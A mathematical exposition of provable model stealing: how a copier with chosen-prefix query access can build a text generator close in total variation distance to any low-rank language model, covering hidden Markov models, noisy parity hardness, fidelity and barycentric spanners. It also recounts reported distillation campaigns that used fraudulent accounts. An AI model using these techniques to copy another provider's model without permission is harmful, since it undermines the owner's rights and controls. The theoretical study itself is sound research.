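# Provable stealing of low-rank language models by querying chosen prefixes

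## The copying problem, the definitions and the theorem

Model stealing means reproducing a machine learning model by sending it queries and reading the answers, without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Distillation, a more neutral term for much the same activity, means training a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing one. Companies routinely distil their own models to get cheaper versions, and some distil other companies' models without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Later that year, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting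 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

People who distill a model this way can test the copy on benchmarks, but they have no guarantee about how it behaves on other text. The theoretical question is whether someone who sees only a model's continuations can efficiently build a copy that provably generates nearly the same text.

The copy need not share the original's weights, or even its architecture. Earlier attacks on language models often targeted particular components, such as the decoding algorithm or the weight matrix of the last layer. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra (2024) studied how to copy a model's whole behaviour, and proved that this is possible for one mathematically defined class of models. Stating their theorem requires a few definitions, and one small example can illustrate them all.

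### A language model as a distribution over sequences

For an alphabet of O tokens and a sequence length T, this theory defines a language model solely as a probability distribution over the O^T possible sequences. For instance, with O = 2 and T = 2, a model that generates each token as an independent fair coin flip gives probability 0.25 to each of 00, 01, 10 and 11.

A real language model generates one token at a time. It fits the definition because the probability of a sequence is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use the same abstraction for present-day systems in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. The fixed sequence length is a simplification.

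The first t tokens of a sequence are its prefix, and the remaining T − t tokens are its continuation. (In the research papers, these are the "history" and the "future".) For a prefix h and a continuation f, Pr[f | h] is the probability that the model continues h with f.

### Hidden Markov models and a two-state example

A hidden Markov model is an old and simple kind of language model. Liu and Moitra call it in some sense the original one, and trace it to Claude Shannon's work of 1951. It has S hidden states. At each step it emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then moves to a new state (possibly the same one), again with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Someone reading the output sees the tokens and never the states. To get the probability of a sequence x₁ … x_T, one sums over every path s₁ … s_(T+1) that the hidden states could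 have taken:

Pr[x₁ … x_T] = Σ Pr[s₁] · Π Pr[emit x_t | s_t] · Pr[move to s_(t+1) | s_t],

where the product runs over t from 1 to T.

The running example has two hidden states, A and B, and two tokens, 0 and 1. It starts in A or B with equal probability. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After emitting each token, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The output therefore tends to alternate between stretches of mostly 1s and stretches of mostly 0s.

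Suppose the first token is a 1. States A and B were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the model emitted this token from A is 0.8. Then the state moves, and the probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next token is therefore another 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. In Liu and Moitra's definition, the model emits a token before the state moves. The opposite order would give the same numbers here, because the move leaves a 50/50 start unchanged, but it would give different numbers with an uneven start.

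The example also shows why recovering the weights is the wrong goal. Swapping the names A and B, along with their probabilities, changes the parameters but not the text, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions.

### The prefix-continuation matrix and its rank

For each length t, the prefix-continuation matrix has one row for every prefix of length t and one column for every continuation of length T − t. The entry in row h and column f is Pr[f | h]. (Liu and Moitra use the transpose, which has the same rank.) With T = 4 and t = 2, the running example gives the first four rows below. The second column gives the probability that the model is in state A after it has produced the prefix and moved.

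| Prefix | Probability of A | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.835 | 0.503 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.358 |
| 01 | 0.567 | 0.358 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.286 |
| 00 | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.503 |
| State A for certain | 1 | 0.592 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| State B for certain | 0 | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.592 |

The last two rows give the continuation probabilities for each hidden state, A and B, rather than for a prefix. Every row above them is a mixture of these two. After the prefix 11, for example, the model is in A with probability 0.835 and in B with probability 0.165, so the probability that it continues with 11 is 0.835 × 0.592 + 0.165 × 0.052 = 0.503. The same weights produce the other three entries in that row. Other prefixes mix the same two rows with different weights.

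The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to write every row as a weighted sum of them, with negative weights allowed. A language model has rank at most S if its prefix-continuation matrix has rank at most S at every length t, and it is low-rank if S is small. Independent coin flips have rank 1, since every prefix has the same row. The table above has rank 2. A model that writes t random bits and then repeats them has a much higher rank. Each prefix allows exactly one continuation and no two prefixes share a continuation, so the rank at length t is 2^t.

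The definition comes from *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023), whose matrix also has columns for continuations that stop before the end of the sequence. These extra columns don't change the rank, because the probability of a shorter continuation is the sum of the probabilities of the full continuations that begin with it.

What happened in the table happens for every hidden Markov model: S hidden states give rank at most S. The proof is short. Take any prefix h of length t and any continuation f, and split the probability according to the state s in which the model finds itself after h:

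Pr[f | h] = Σ_s Pr[state s | h] · Pr[f | state s].

The last factor does not depend on h because, by the Markov property, the prefix carries no further information about what comes next once the current state is known. Huang, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models*, base a matrix factorisation on the same independence of past and future. We can read the equation as a product of two matrices. The left matrix has a row for each prefix and S columns, and contains the probabilities of the states. The right matrix has S rows and a column for each continuation, and contains the probability that each state generates each continuation. Every row of the product is a weighted sum of the S rows of the right matrix, so the product has rank at most S. The argument works at every t, which completes the proof.

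If the model can never produce some prefix h, Pr[f | h] is undefined, and Kakade and colleagues point out that different ways of filling in that row can lead to different ranks. For hidden Markov models, they treat all S states as equally likely after an impossible prefix, and the bound still holds. The running example can produce every prefix, so it doesn't have this problem.

The rank can be smaller than the number of hidden states. If A and B both emitted 1 with probability 0.5, there would still be two states, but all rows would be identical and the rank would be 1. Kakade and colleagues note that the gap can be exponential, because the weights on hidden states must be probabilities, whereas the definition of rank also allows negative weights. Low-rank language models are therefore a wider class than hidden Markov models with few states. Huang and colleagues study a similarly wider class,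 called quasi-HMMs, in which the matrices that update the state may have negative entries.

How well the class describes real systems is an empirical question. Golowich and colleagues consider hidden Markov models too simple to generate meaningful language.

### What the copier may ask

The copier works by conditional queries. In each one, it names a prefix h of any length t < T and receives one continuation f of length T − t, drawn with probability Pr[f | h]. In the running example, where T = 4, a copier that names the prefix 11 receives the continuation 11 about half the time and 00 about one time in seven. Naming the empty prefix yields a complete sequence of length T. Repeating a query yields an independent draw.

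The copier sees only text, not probabilities. To learn that 11 follows 11 with probability 0.503, they would have to query the prefix 11 many times and count how often 11 comes next. Kakade and colleagues introduced this form of access for learning hidden Markov models. They also consider a much stronger form, in which the copier chooses both h and f and receives the exact value of Pr[f | h].

A variant of the conditional query returns only the next token. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, call it the "simplest and most general" of the kinds of access they consider. Either kind of query can simulate the other using at most T queries, because a copier can keep only the first token of a continuation, or build a continuation by asking for one token at a time.

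Unlike a passive reader, the copier can choose the prefix. Random sequences alone are probably not enough to copy the model, because a hidden Markov model can encode noisy parity, which computer scientists believe is intractable to learn from random examples.

### Measuring how close a copy is

Total variation distance is the measure of success in the theorem. For an original P and a copy Q it is half the sum, over all sequences, of the absolute difference between their probabilities:

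TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It also equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, which makes it easy to interpret.

Suppose someone copying the running example notices that half of all tokens are 1s and uses a fair coin as the copy. The coin matches every single-token frequency exactly, but it gets the probabilities of pairs wrong. At T = 2, the original produces 11 and 00 with probability 0.322 each and 10 and 01 with probability 0.178 each, while the coin gives all four sequences probability 0.25. Each probability is off by 0.072, so half the sum of the four errors is 0.144. This is also the difference in the probability that the two tokens agree, which is 0.644 under the original and 0.5 under the coin.

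At a distance of 0.05, the probability that any yes-or-no test on a single generated text comes out "yes" differs by at most five percentage points between the two models. The distance compares whole sequences generated from the start, so a copy can be very close by this measure and still go badly wrong after a prefix that the original would almost never generate.

KL divergence, or relative entropy, compares probabilities by their ratio:

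KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence is not symmetric. In the example above, using natural logarithms, the divergence of the original from the coin is 0.0421, and that of the coin from the original is 0.0433. The divergence is infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that P can produce. Price and colleagues note that this can happen for an ordinary reason, such as one provider of a model sampling from the 20 most likely next tokens and another from the 30 most likely. Total variation distance remains finite in such cases because it never exceeds 1.

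KL divergence is convenient for whole sequences, though, because it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Price and colleagues observe that total variation distance doesn't decompose this way. Liu and Moitra state their theorem in terms of total variation distance but use KL divergence in their method of generating text.

### The theorem

Suppose a copier has conditional query access to an unknown distribution of rank S over sequences of length T, with an alphabet of O tokens. Liu and Moitra prove the following for any target η between 0 and 1.

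- There is an algorithm whose number of conditional queries and whose running time are both polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability 1 − η it outputs a description of a distribution within η of the original in total variation distance.
- There is an algorithm that generates sequences from that description, in time polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η).

The parameter η bounds both the error of the copy and the chance that the procedure fails. With η = 0.05, the copier gets a model within 0.05 of the original at least 95 times in 100. A polynomial bound does not grow exponentially with the length of the text, but its exponents can still be large.

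The copier queries the original model only while learning. Once the description is finished, they can generate as much text as they like, even if the owner cuts off access.

Liu and Moitra, both at MIT, posted the preprint in November 2024. The final version, Liu and Moitra (2025), appeared under the same title in the June 2025 proceedings of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The paper settled whether an efficient algorithm exists for learning *any* low-rank distribution from conditional samples, a question that Kakade and colleagues had left open. The algorithm by Kakade and colleagues needed an additional condition that some hidden Markov models do not meet.

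### Why low rank alone is not enough

Under the assumption, every row of the prefix-continuation matrix is a combination of S rows, but the matrix is generally too large to find those rows and write them down. It has O^t rows and O^(T−t) columns. In the running example with T = 100, the matrix at t = 50 has rank 2 but 2^50 rows, more than a quadrillion, and just as many columns. Each of the two rows that span it is therefore a list of more than a quadrillion numbers. With a realistic alphabet, the matrix becomes too large at much shorter lengths. Price and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Qwen models as 151,643 tokens, so there are more than 10^103 prefixes of 20 tokens.

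The copier also cannot estimate individual entries by counting how often each continuation appears, because they will never see nearly any continuation twice. In the running example, the chance that two 50-token continuations of the same 50-token prefix match is below one in a hundred billion.

A hidden Markov model has a short description. Ten numbers specify the running example: two starting probabilities, four for the moves between states and four for the emissions. But the copier cannot see the states, and a general low-rank model may have no such description with few states. Kakade and colleagues state that low rank alone does not yield an efficient representation, and that an algorithm must use further structure.

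That structure is the relation between the matrices for successive lengths. For any token o, Pr[of | h] = Pr[o | h] · Pr[f | ho], where of is the continuation that starts with o and ho is the prefix with o added. So the row for a prefix already contains, up to scaling, the rows for all its one-token extensions. In the table, the prefix 11 continues with 11 with probability 0.503 and with 10 with probability 0.198, so the next token is 1 with probability 0.701. Dividing 0.503 by 0.701 gives 0.717, the entry for another 1 in the row of the prefix 111 in the next matrix.

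## Why random samples are not enough, and what chosen prefixes add

Copying a low-rank model from random samples of its output alone is believed to be computationally hard, even at rank 2. The standard evidence is noisy parity, the problem of finding which bits of random strings were added modulo 2 when the reported sums are sometimes wrong.

### Noisy parity as a language model of rank 2

Noisy parity can be written as a language model that produces T − 1 random bits and then a label. The label is 0 if the number of 1s in a secret subset I of the positions is even and 1 if it is odd, but the model flips the label with some probability α below one half.

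Take T = 4, with positions 1 and 3 secret and α = 0.1. The prefix-continuation matrix at t = 2 has these rows, where each continuation consists of the third bit and the label:

| Prefix | Parity of secret bits so far | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

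After the prefix 10, for instance, the secret bits so far sum to 1. The third bit is 0 with probability 0.5, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9, so the continuation 01 has probability 0.45.

The same thing happens at any length. Let p(h) be the parity of the secret bits in the prefix and q(f) the parity of the secret bits in the continuation. Then Pr[f | h] is (1 − α)/2^(T−1−t) if the label in f equals p(h) + q(f) modulo 2, and α/2^(T−1−t) otherwise. This probability depends on the prefix only through p(h), which has two possible values, so there are at most two different rows at each length and the rank is at most 2.

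Kakade and colleagues write the same distribution as a hidden Markov model with 4T states, each recording the position, the bit to emit and the parity so far. They give a looser rank bound of 2T, but their proof relies on the same two rows.

### Why reading samples does not help much

Without noise, the problem is easy. Each sample gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions belong to I, and Gaussian elimination finds I from slightly more than T samples. But elimination adds equations together, so noise accumulates. A sum of k equations is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2α)^k. At α = 0.1 and k = 50, that exceeds one half by only 0.000007.

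Simple statistics don't help either. In the example above, the label agrees with the first bit exactly half the time, and likewise with the third. The pattern shows up only when one looks at the label and all the secret positions together. A copier could find the right subset by testing all 2^(T−1) subsets against a number of samples proportional to T. The samples therefore contain enough information to identify the subset, but finding it in reasonable time is difficult.

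Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that is faster than exhaustive search. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes it as subexponential, meaning its running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of bits. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

### From noisy parity to hidden Markov models

Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, argue that no efficient algorithm learns every hidden Markov model from random samples, because anyone who had one could use it to solve noisy parity. Their reduction lets the transition probabilities differ from one position to the next, so it needs only four hidden states. They only sketch the proof, but the steps are easy to fill in.

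If we attach each label to the end of its string of bits, the noisy parity examples become samples from a hidden Markov model. If the algorithm exists, it can use these samples to produce a copy Q of that model. We can then predict the label of a new string x by comparing Q(x0) with Q(x1) and choosing the label with the higher probability.

Each string on which this prediction is wrong adds at least (1 − 2α)/2^(T−1) to the sum of absolute differences between the original and the copy. A copy within total variation distance η of the original is therefore wrong on at most a fraction 2η/(1 − 2α) of strings. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is 12.5%. We can test whether position i is secret by flipping bit i in many random strings and checking whether the predicted label changes for most of them. The predictions before and after the flip are both right at least 75% of the time, so the majority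 result gives the answer.

The argument assumes that one can compute probabilities under the copy, or at least run it from a given prefix. Mossel and Roch adapted the argument from an earlier result about learning "with an evaluator", meaning a copy that returns the probability of any sequence.

Despite the reduction, some hidden Markov models can be learned efficiently from random samples alone. Mossel and Roch also gave an algorithm that does this when the determinants of the transition and emission matrices are not too close to zero. The two-state running example meets this condition, since its determinants are 0.8 and 0.6, but the noisy parity model does not, since all its determinants are zero.

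### What "believed hard" means

The hardness of noisy parity is a conjecture, which Mossel and Roch trace to work by Michael Kearns. The conjecture is that, for some noise rate below one half, no polynomial-time algorithm learns parities from random examples. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses a more exact version in a new hardness proof. It assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability once the strings are long enough.

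The main evidence that noisy parity is hard is that people, including cryptographers, have tried for decades to find a fast algorithm for it and failed. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography. They also point out that this assumption has weaker theoretical support than the one for learning with errors (LWE), a related problem with arithmetic modulo a larger number. Researchers have shown that solving random instances of LWE would also solve the worst instances of certain other problems. The similar results for noisy parity that Aggarwal and colleagues build on cover only noise rates very close to one half.

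The noisy parity conjecture appears to stand as of early December 2026, though several related conjectures suffered setbacks this autumn. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability, a basic logic problem, requires exponential time. The new algorithm is subexponential, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation does not contradict the noisy parity conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

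In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. This is relevant here because noisy parity is the binary analogue of LWE, as *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) notes. But Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also describes generic LWE as apparently unbroken. Neither discusses noisy parity, and an algorithm for one problem need not work for the other. Still, a long record of failed attempts is weaker evidence of hardness than it was a year ago.

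### Breaking noisy parity with chosen prefixes

A copier who can choose prefixes doesn't need to solve the hard problem. To find out whether position i is secret, they query the prefix of length T − 1 that has a 1 in position i and 0s everywhere else. Its parity over the secret positions is 1 if i is secret and 0 if it isn't. The model returns the correct label with probability 1 − α, and the noise is independent each time, so the copier repeats the query and takes a majority vote.

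Suppose α = 0.1 and the copier makes n = 100 queries for each position. The majority is wrong only if at least half the labels are wrong, when the expected share is one tenth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

Pr[majority wrong] ≤ exp(−2n(½ − α)²) = exp(−32) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

For a string of 1,000 bits, the copier makes 100,000 queries, and the chance of any mistake is below 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. They then know the secret subset and can estimate α by counting, which gives them the whole model.

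The copier gains from choosing these prefixes because they would almost never appear in the model's own random samples. With 100 random bits, about one sample in 10^28 contains exactly one 1.

Kakade and colleagues describe this trick and note that it is tailored to noisy parity. It works because the copier already knows the kind of model and which prefixes are informative. For a general low-rank model, the copier would have to discover the informative prefixes.

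### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin solved a simpler version of that problem in 1987. Her L* algorithm learns a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the final state determines whether the machine accepts the string. L* uses two kinds of queries, which test whether the machine accepts a particular string and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the algorithm receives a string that the proposed machine classifies incorrectly.

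The learner keeps a table with prefixes as rows and test endings as columns. Each entry records whether the machine accepts the prefix followed by the ending. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. If adding one symbol to a listed prefix produces a row that is not yet in the table, the learner has found a new state and adds the extended prefix to the table. Otherwise the table describes a complete machine, which the learner proposes. If the proposal is wrong, a counterexample yields a new test ending that separates two prefixes the learner had treated as equivalent.

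For example, if a machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the empty prefix gives "accept" and the prefix 1 gives "reject", so there are at least two states. The prefix 11 gives "accept" again and has the same row as the empty prefix, so it does not need a third state. Each addition brings the learner closer to the true number of states, so the process stops after polynomially many questions.

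### Learning from exact probabilities

The 2023 paper by Kakade and colleagues extends this idea from automata to low-rank distributions. The entries of the table become probabilities, and a prefix counts as new only if its row is not a weighted sum of the rows already listed. Their first algorithm uses both random sequences and exact values of Pr[f | h].

1. For each length, the copier keeps a short list of prefixes and an equally short list of test continuations, starting with one of each.
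2. They ask for the probability of each test continuation after each listed prefix and its one-token extensions. By solving linear equations, they express the extensions of the listed prefixes of length t in terms of the listed prefixes of length t + 1. Chaining these solutions together gives a predicted probability for any sequence.
3. They draw random sequences and compare the predictions with the exact probabilities.
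4. If a prediction is wrong, they find a length at which it first goes wrong. They add the sampled prefix of that length to one list, and the continuation that exposed the error to the other. The rank of the small table goes up by one.

In the noisy parity example, the prefixes 00 and 10 and the continuations 00 and 01 are enough at length 2, because they form a two-by-two table of rank 2, with 0.45 on the diagonal and 0.05 off it.

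The rank is at most S at each of the T lengths, so step 4 happens at most ST times. Once polynomially many random sequences produce no mismatch, the copy is close to the original in total variation distance with high probability. Kakade and colleagues prove this for any distribution of rank S, with a running time polynomial in S, T and 1/η. For simplicity, they assume a vocabulary of two tokens.

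### Why sampling noise breaks the method

A copier who sees only text has to estimate these probabilities, so the test in step 3 fails. Suppose the model generates fair coin flips, so that all rows are identical and the rank is 1. With about 10,000 queries per prefix, the copier might estimate the next-token probabilities after two prefixes as (0.503, 0.497) and (0.498, 0.502). These rows differ, so the small table of estimates has rank 2. A larger table of estimates would appear to have an even higher rank, and the copier would keep adding prefixes that contribute only noise.

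Solving the linear equations makes this worse. If the estimate for a third prefix is (0.510, 0.490), the only weights that produce it from the first two are 2.4 and −1.4. These weights come entirely from sampling error, and they magnify any error in the two rows they combine. The copier multiplies such solutions together for every token in the sequence, so the error can grow exponentially with the sequence length T.

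Real differences between rows can also be hard to detect numerically. In noisy parity, each entry of the matrix is around 2^−(T−t), so the two rows are both nearly the zero vector even though they predict opposite labels. Kakade and colleagues therefore divide each entry by the typical probability of its continuation before comparing rows. How well this works depends on a quantity they call fidelity.

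### Fidelity

For each length t, choose a set B of prefixes whose rows span all the others. Let d(f) be the average of Pr[f | b] over the prefixes b in B. Then form a matrix with one row and one column for every prefix of length t, whose entry for the prefixes h and h′ is

K(h, h′) = √(Pr[h] · Pr[h′]) · Σ_f Pr[f | h] · Pr[f | h′] / d(f).

The distribution has fidelity Δ if one can choose these sets so that, at every length, B has at most 1/Δ members and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K is at least Δ. Each non-zero eigenvalue measures how strong one pattern of variation among the rows is, on average, over the prefixes that the model generates. Low fidelity means that some pattern is very weak or appears only after very rare prefixes.

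The second algorithm by Kakade and colleagues needs only conditional queries. Its cost is polynomial in S, O, T, 1/η and 1/Δ. If the fidelity is high, a random sample of prefixes spans the rest well enough, so the copier doesn't have to search for them. Several families of models that researchers had already studied have high fidelity:

- For noisy parity it is at least (1 − 2α)²/2, whatever the length. At α = 0.1 this is 0.32.
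- For hidden Markov models whose transition and emission matrices have full column rank, Kakade and colleagues bound it below by the square of the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities for the first two tokens. In the running example that singular value is 0.322 − 0.178 = 0.144, so the bound is about 0.021.
- For a class of models with more hidden states than tokens, which Vatsal Sharan and colleagues studied in 2017, it is at least one over a polynomial in the number of states.

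Even in these cases the guarantee is loose. In the proof, the number of prefixes to sample grows as the eighth power of 1/Δ. In the running example Δ is 0.021, which gives more than 10^13 prefixes, ignoring constant factors, although two would be enough.

Fidelity can also be exponentially small. Consider a model that produces fair coin flips, except that one secret prefix of k bits is always followed by a 1. At length k there are two different rows, one for the secret prefix and one for all the others, and the rank is 2. But the secret prefix occurs with probability 2^−k, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K is at most 2^−k. With k = 50, the fidelity is below 10⁻¹⁵ and the bound on the running time is too large to be useful.

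Yet this model is trivial to copy. A fair coin is within 2^−(k+1) of it in total variation distance, because the two differ only after a prefix that almost never occurs. A copier can't be expected to find the secret prefix, and the theorem's measure of success doesn't require it to. In this example, at least, low fidelity is an obstacle to the proof but doesn't make the model hard to copy.

### The open problem

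Kakade and colleagues suspected this was true in general. They had no evidence that low-fidelity models were hard to copy by conditional queries, and they posed the general case as Open Problem 1.6.

They also had a good idea of the main obstacle, which was keeping errors from compounding along the sequence without assuming fidelity. The natural remedy was to ignore the faint patterns, as one can in the example of the secret prefix, but they could not show that what remained would still have low rank. They could already find suitable prefixes without fidelity, using a method that assumes every possible next token has at least some minimum probability.

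Liu and Moitra solved the problem without relying on fidelity. Their algorithm chooses prefixes that form a barycentric spanner, which keeps the weights in the combinations bounded. It also limits how errors compound by applying a KL projection at each step of generation.

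## How a few prefixes can stand for all the others

Liu and Moitra first explain their algorithm for an idealised copier, who knows every entry of every prefix-continuation matrix exactly and has unlimited computing time. The copier still has to replace these exponentially large matrices with a short description that can be used to generate text. To do so, the copier chooses a few spanning prefixes of each length and records how those of one length relate to those of the next. Liu and Moitra credit many of the ideas in this idealised version to Kakade and colleagues.

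### Barycentric spanners

Low rank guarantees that S rows are enough to build all the others, but it puts no limit on the size of the weights. A barycentric spanner adds that limit. Vectors v₁, …, v_s form a (C, γ)-spanner for a collection of vectors if every vector z in the collection has coefficients c₁, …, c_s, all between −C and C, such that

‖z − (c₁v₁ + … + c_s v_s)‖₁ ≤ γ.

The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. C bounds the coefficients and γ bounds the error. In the copying problem, the collection consists of all the rows of the matrix at some length t, and the vectors v₁, …, v_s are the rows of the spanning prefixes. The L1 distance is suitable here because half the distance between two rows is the total variation distance between their distributions of continuations. The idealised copier makes no errors, so in that case γ = 0.

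Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg introduced barycentric spanners in 2004, in work on choosing routes through a network with unknown delays. In their original definition, C is 1, γ is 0, and the spanning vectors come from the collection itself.

In the two-state running example with T = 4, the prefixes 11 and 00 form a (1, 0)-spanner at length 2. The probability of state A is 0.835 after 11 and 0.165 after 00. After 10 it is 0.433, which is 0.40 × 0.835 + 0.60 × 0.165. Each row depends linearly on this probability alone, so the same weights work for the whole row. Row 10 is therefore 0.40 times row 11 plus 0.60 times row 00. For instance, its entry for the continuation 11 is 0.40 × 0.503 + 0.60 × 0.141 = 0.286, as in the table of the first section. Similarly, row 01 is 0.60 times row 11 plus 0.40 times row 00. A copier who cannot see the states can find these weights by solving linear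 equations in the rows.

The coefficients always add up to 1 when the combination is exact, because the entries of every row add up to 1. They need not be positive, though. Consider a model with T = 2 and four tokens a, b, c and d, in which the first token allows two equally likely second tokens:

| First token | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
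| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Row d equals row a minus row b plus row c, so rows a, b and c span the matrix. No average of these three rows with positive weights gives row d, and a hidden Markov model would need four states to produce this table. The copier needs only three prefixes because it allows negative coefficients.

### Why the coefficients must stay small

At rank 2, any two different rows span all the others. In the running example, the copier could therefore use the prefixes 10 and 01 instead of 11 and 00. They would then build row 11 with coefficients of −1.99 on row 10 and 2.99 on row 01.

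This works with exact probabilities, and Kakade and colleagues' algorithm for that case puts no limit on the coefficients. But suppose the copier's value for Pr[11 | 10] is 0.01 too high and the one for Pr[11 | 01] is 0.01 too low. Multiplied by their coefficients, the errors add up to 1.99 × 0.01 + 2.99 × 0.01, or about 0.05, so the copier predicts 0.453 for Pr[11 | 11] instead of the true 0.503. With 11 and 00 as spanning prefixes, errors of 0.01 in both rows could shift an entry of row 10 by at most 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.01.

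The rows in this example all lie on a line segment between the row for state A and the row for state B. Rows 11 and 00 are the outermost, so a copier that picks them only has to interpolate to get the others. Rows 10 and 01 are close together near the middle, and a copier that picks them has to extrapolate to reach row 11. If these two rows were even closer, the coefficients could be in the thousands.

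If each of the S spanning rows has an L1 error of at most ε, a combination with coefficients c₁, …, c_S has an L1 error of at most (|c₁| + … + |c_S|) · ε. If no coefficient is larger than C in absolute value, the error is at most CSε. *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (2018) uses spanners in a different learning problem for the same reason. When the entries contain sampling noise, it isn't enough for the rows to form a basis, because the coefficients also have to be small.

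### A spanner with coefficients of at most 1 always exists

The proof uses determinants. Suppose the rows at length t span a space of dimension k, where k ≤ S. Choose coordinates for this space so that each row becomes a list of k numbers and any k rows form a k × k matrix. The absolute value of this matrix's determinant is the volume of the slanted box with those k rows as edges.

Let v₁, …, v_k be the k rows with the largest volume. The volume isn't zero, because the rows span the space. Any row z in the collection can then be written in exactly one way as c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, and Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each coefficient as a ratio of determinants:

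c_j = det(v₁, …, z, …, v_k) / det(v₁, …, v_j, …, v_k),

where z takes the place of v_j in the numerator. Both determinants belong to sets of k rows from the same collection. The set in the denominator has the largest volume of all such sets, so the ratio is between −1 and 1. This holds for every j and every z, which completes the proof.

The result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a different choice multiplies every determinant by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) extends the proof to long vectors in a low-dimensional space without choosing coordinates, by taking the determinant of a rectangular matrix multiplied by its own transpose.

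In the running example, the probabilities of states A and B can serve as coordinates. Two prefixes with probabilities a and a′ of state A then have the determinant

a(1 − a′) − a′(1 − a) = a − a′.

The volume is the difference between the two probabilities. For 11 and 00 it is 0.671, the largest of any pair, and for 10 and 01 it is 0.135.

### Finding a spanner by exchanging vectors

Searching directly for the largest volume is impractical, even with every row written out. *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to find a set whose volume is within a factor of about 0.94 of the maximum.

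Fortunately, the copier doesn't need the largest volume. The proof above only requires that no exchange of a single row would increase the volume, and one can look for such a set by making one exchange at a time. If the copier accepted every improvement, however small, they might make a very large number of exchanges. Awerbuch and Kleinberg therefore accept an exchange only if it multiplies the volume by more than some fixed factor above 1. Liu and Moitra use the factor 2:

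1. The copier starts with k rows that span the space.
2. They write every other row as a combination of these k rows.
3. If a row z has a coefficient c_j larger than 2 in absolute value, they replace v_j with z. By Cramer's rule, this multiplies the volume by |c_j|, so the volume more than doubles. They then return to step 2.
4. If there is no such row, they stop. The k rows are a (2, 0)-spanner.

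Suppose the copier starts with the poor choice of 10 and 01. Row 11 has a coefficient of 2.99 on row 01, so the copier replaces 01 with 11, and the volume rises from 0.135 to 0.403. With 10 and 11 as the spanning prefixes, row 00 has coefficients of 1.67 and −0.67, and row 01 has coefficients of 0.67 and 0.33. All are below 2, so the procedure stops. With a threshold of 1.5, the copier would also replace 10 with 00 and reach the best possible pair.

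The procedure must end, because the volume can't exceed the maximum. With a good start it ends quickly. Let the copier begin with the longest row and keep adding the row farthest from the space spanned by the rows chosen so far. Call these distances r₁, …, r_k, where r₁ is the length of the first row. The starting volume is their product. Now measure all rows along perpendicular axes, one for the new direction that each chosen row added. No row in the collection has a jth coordinate larger than r_j in absolute value, since the copier would otherwise have chosen that row at step j. Hadamard's inequality, which limits the determinant of a matrix with bounded entries, then shows that no k rows have a volume above

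k^(k/2) · r₁ · r₂ ⋯ r_k.

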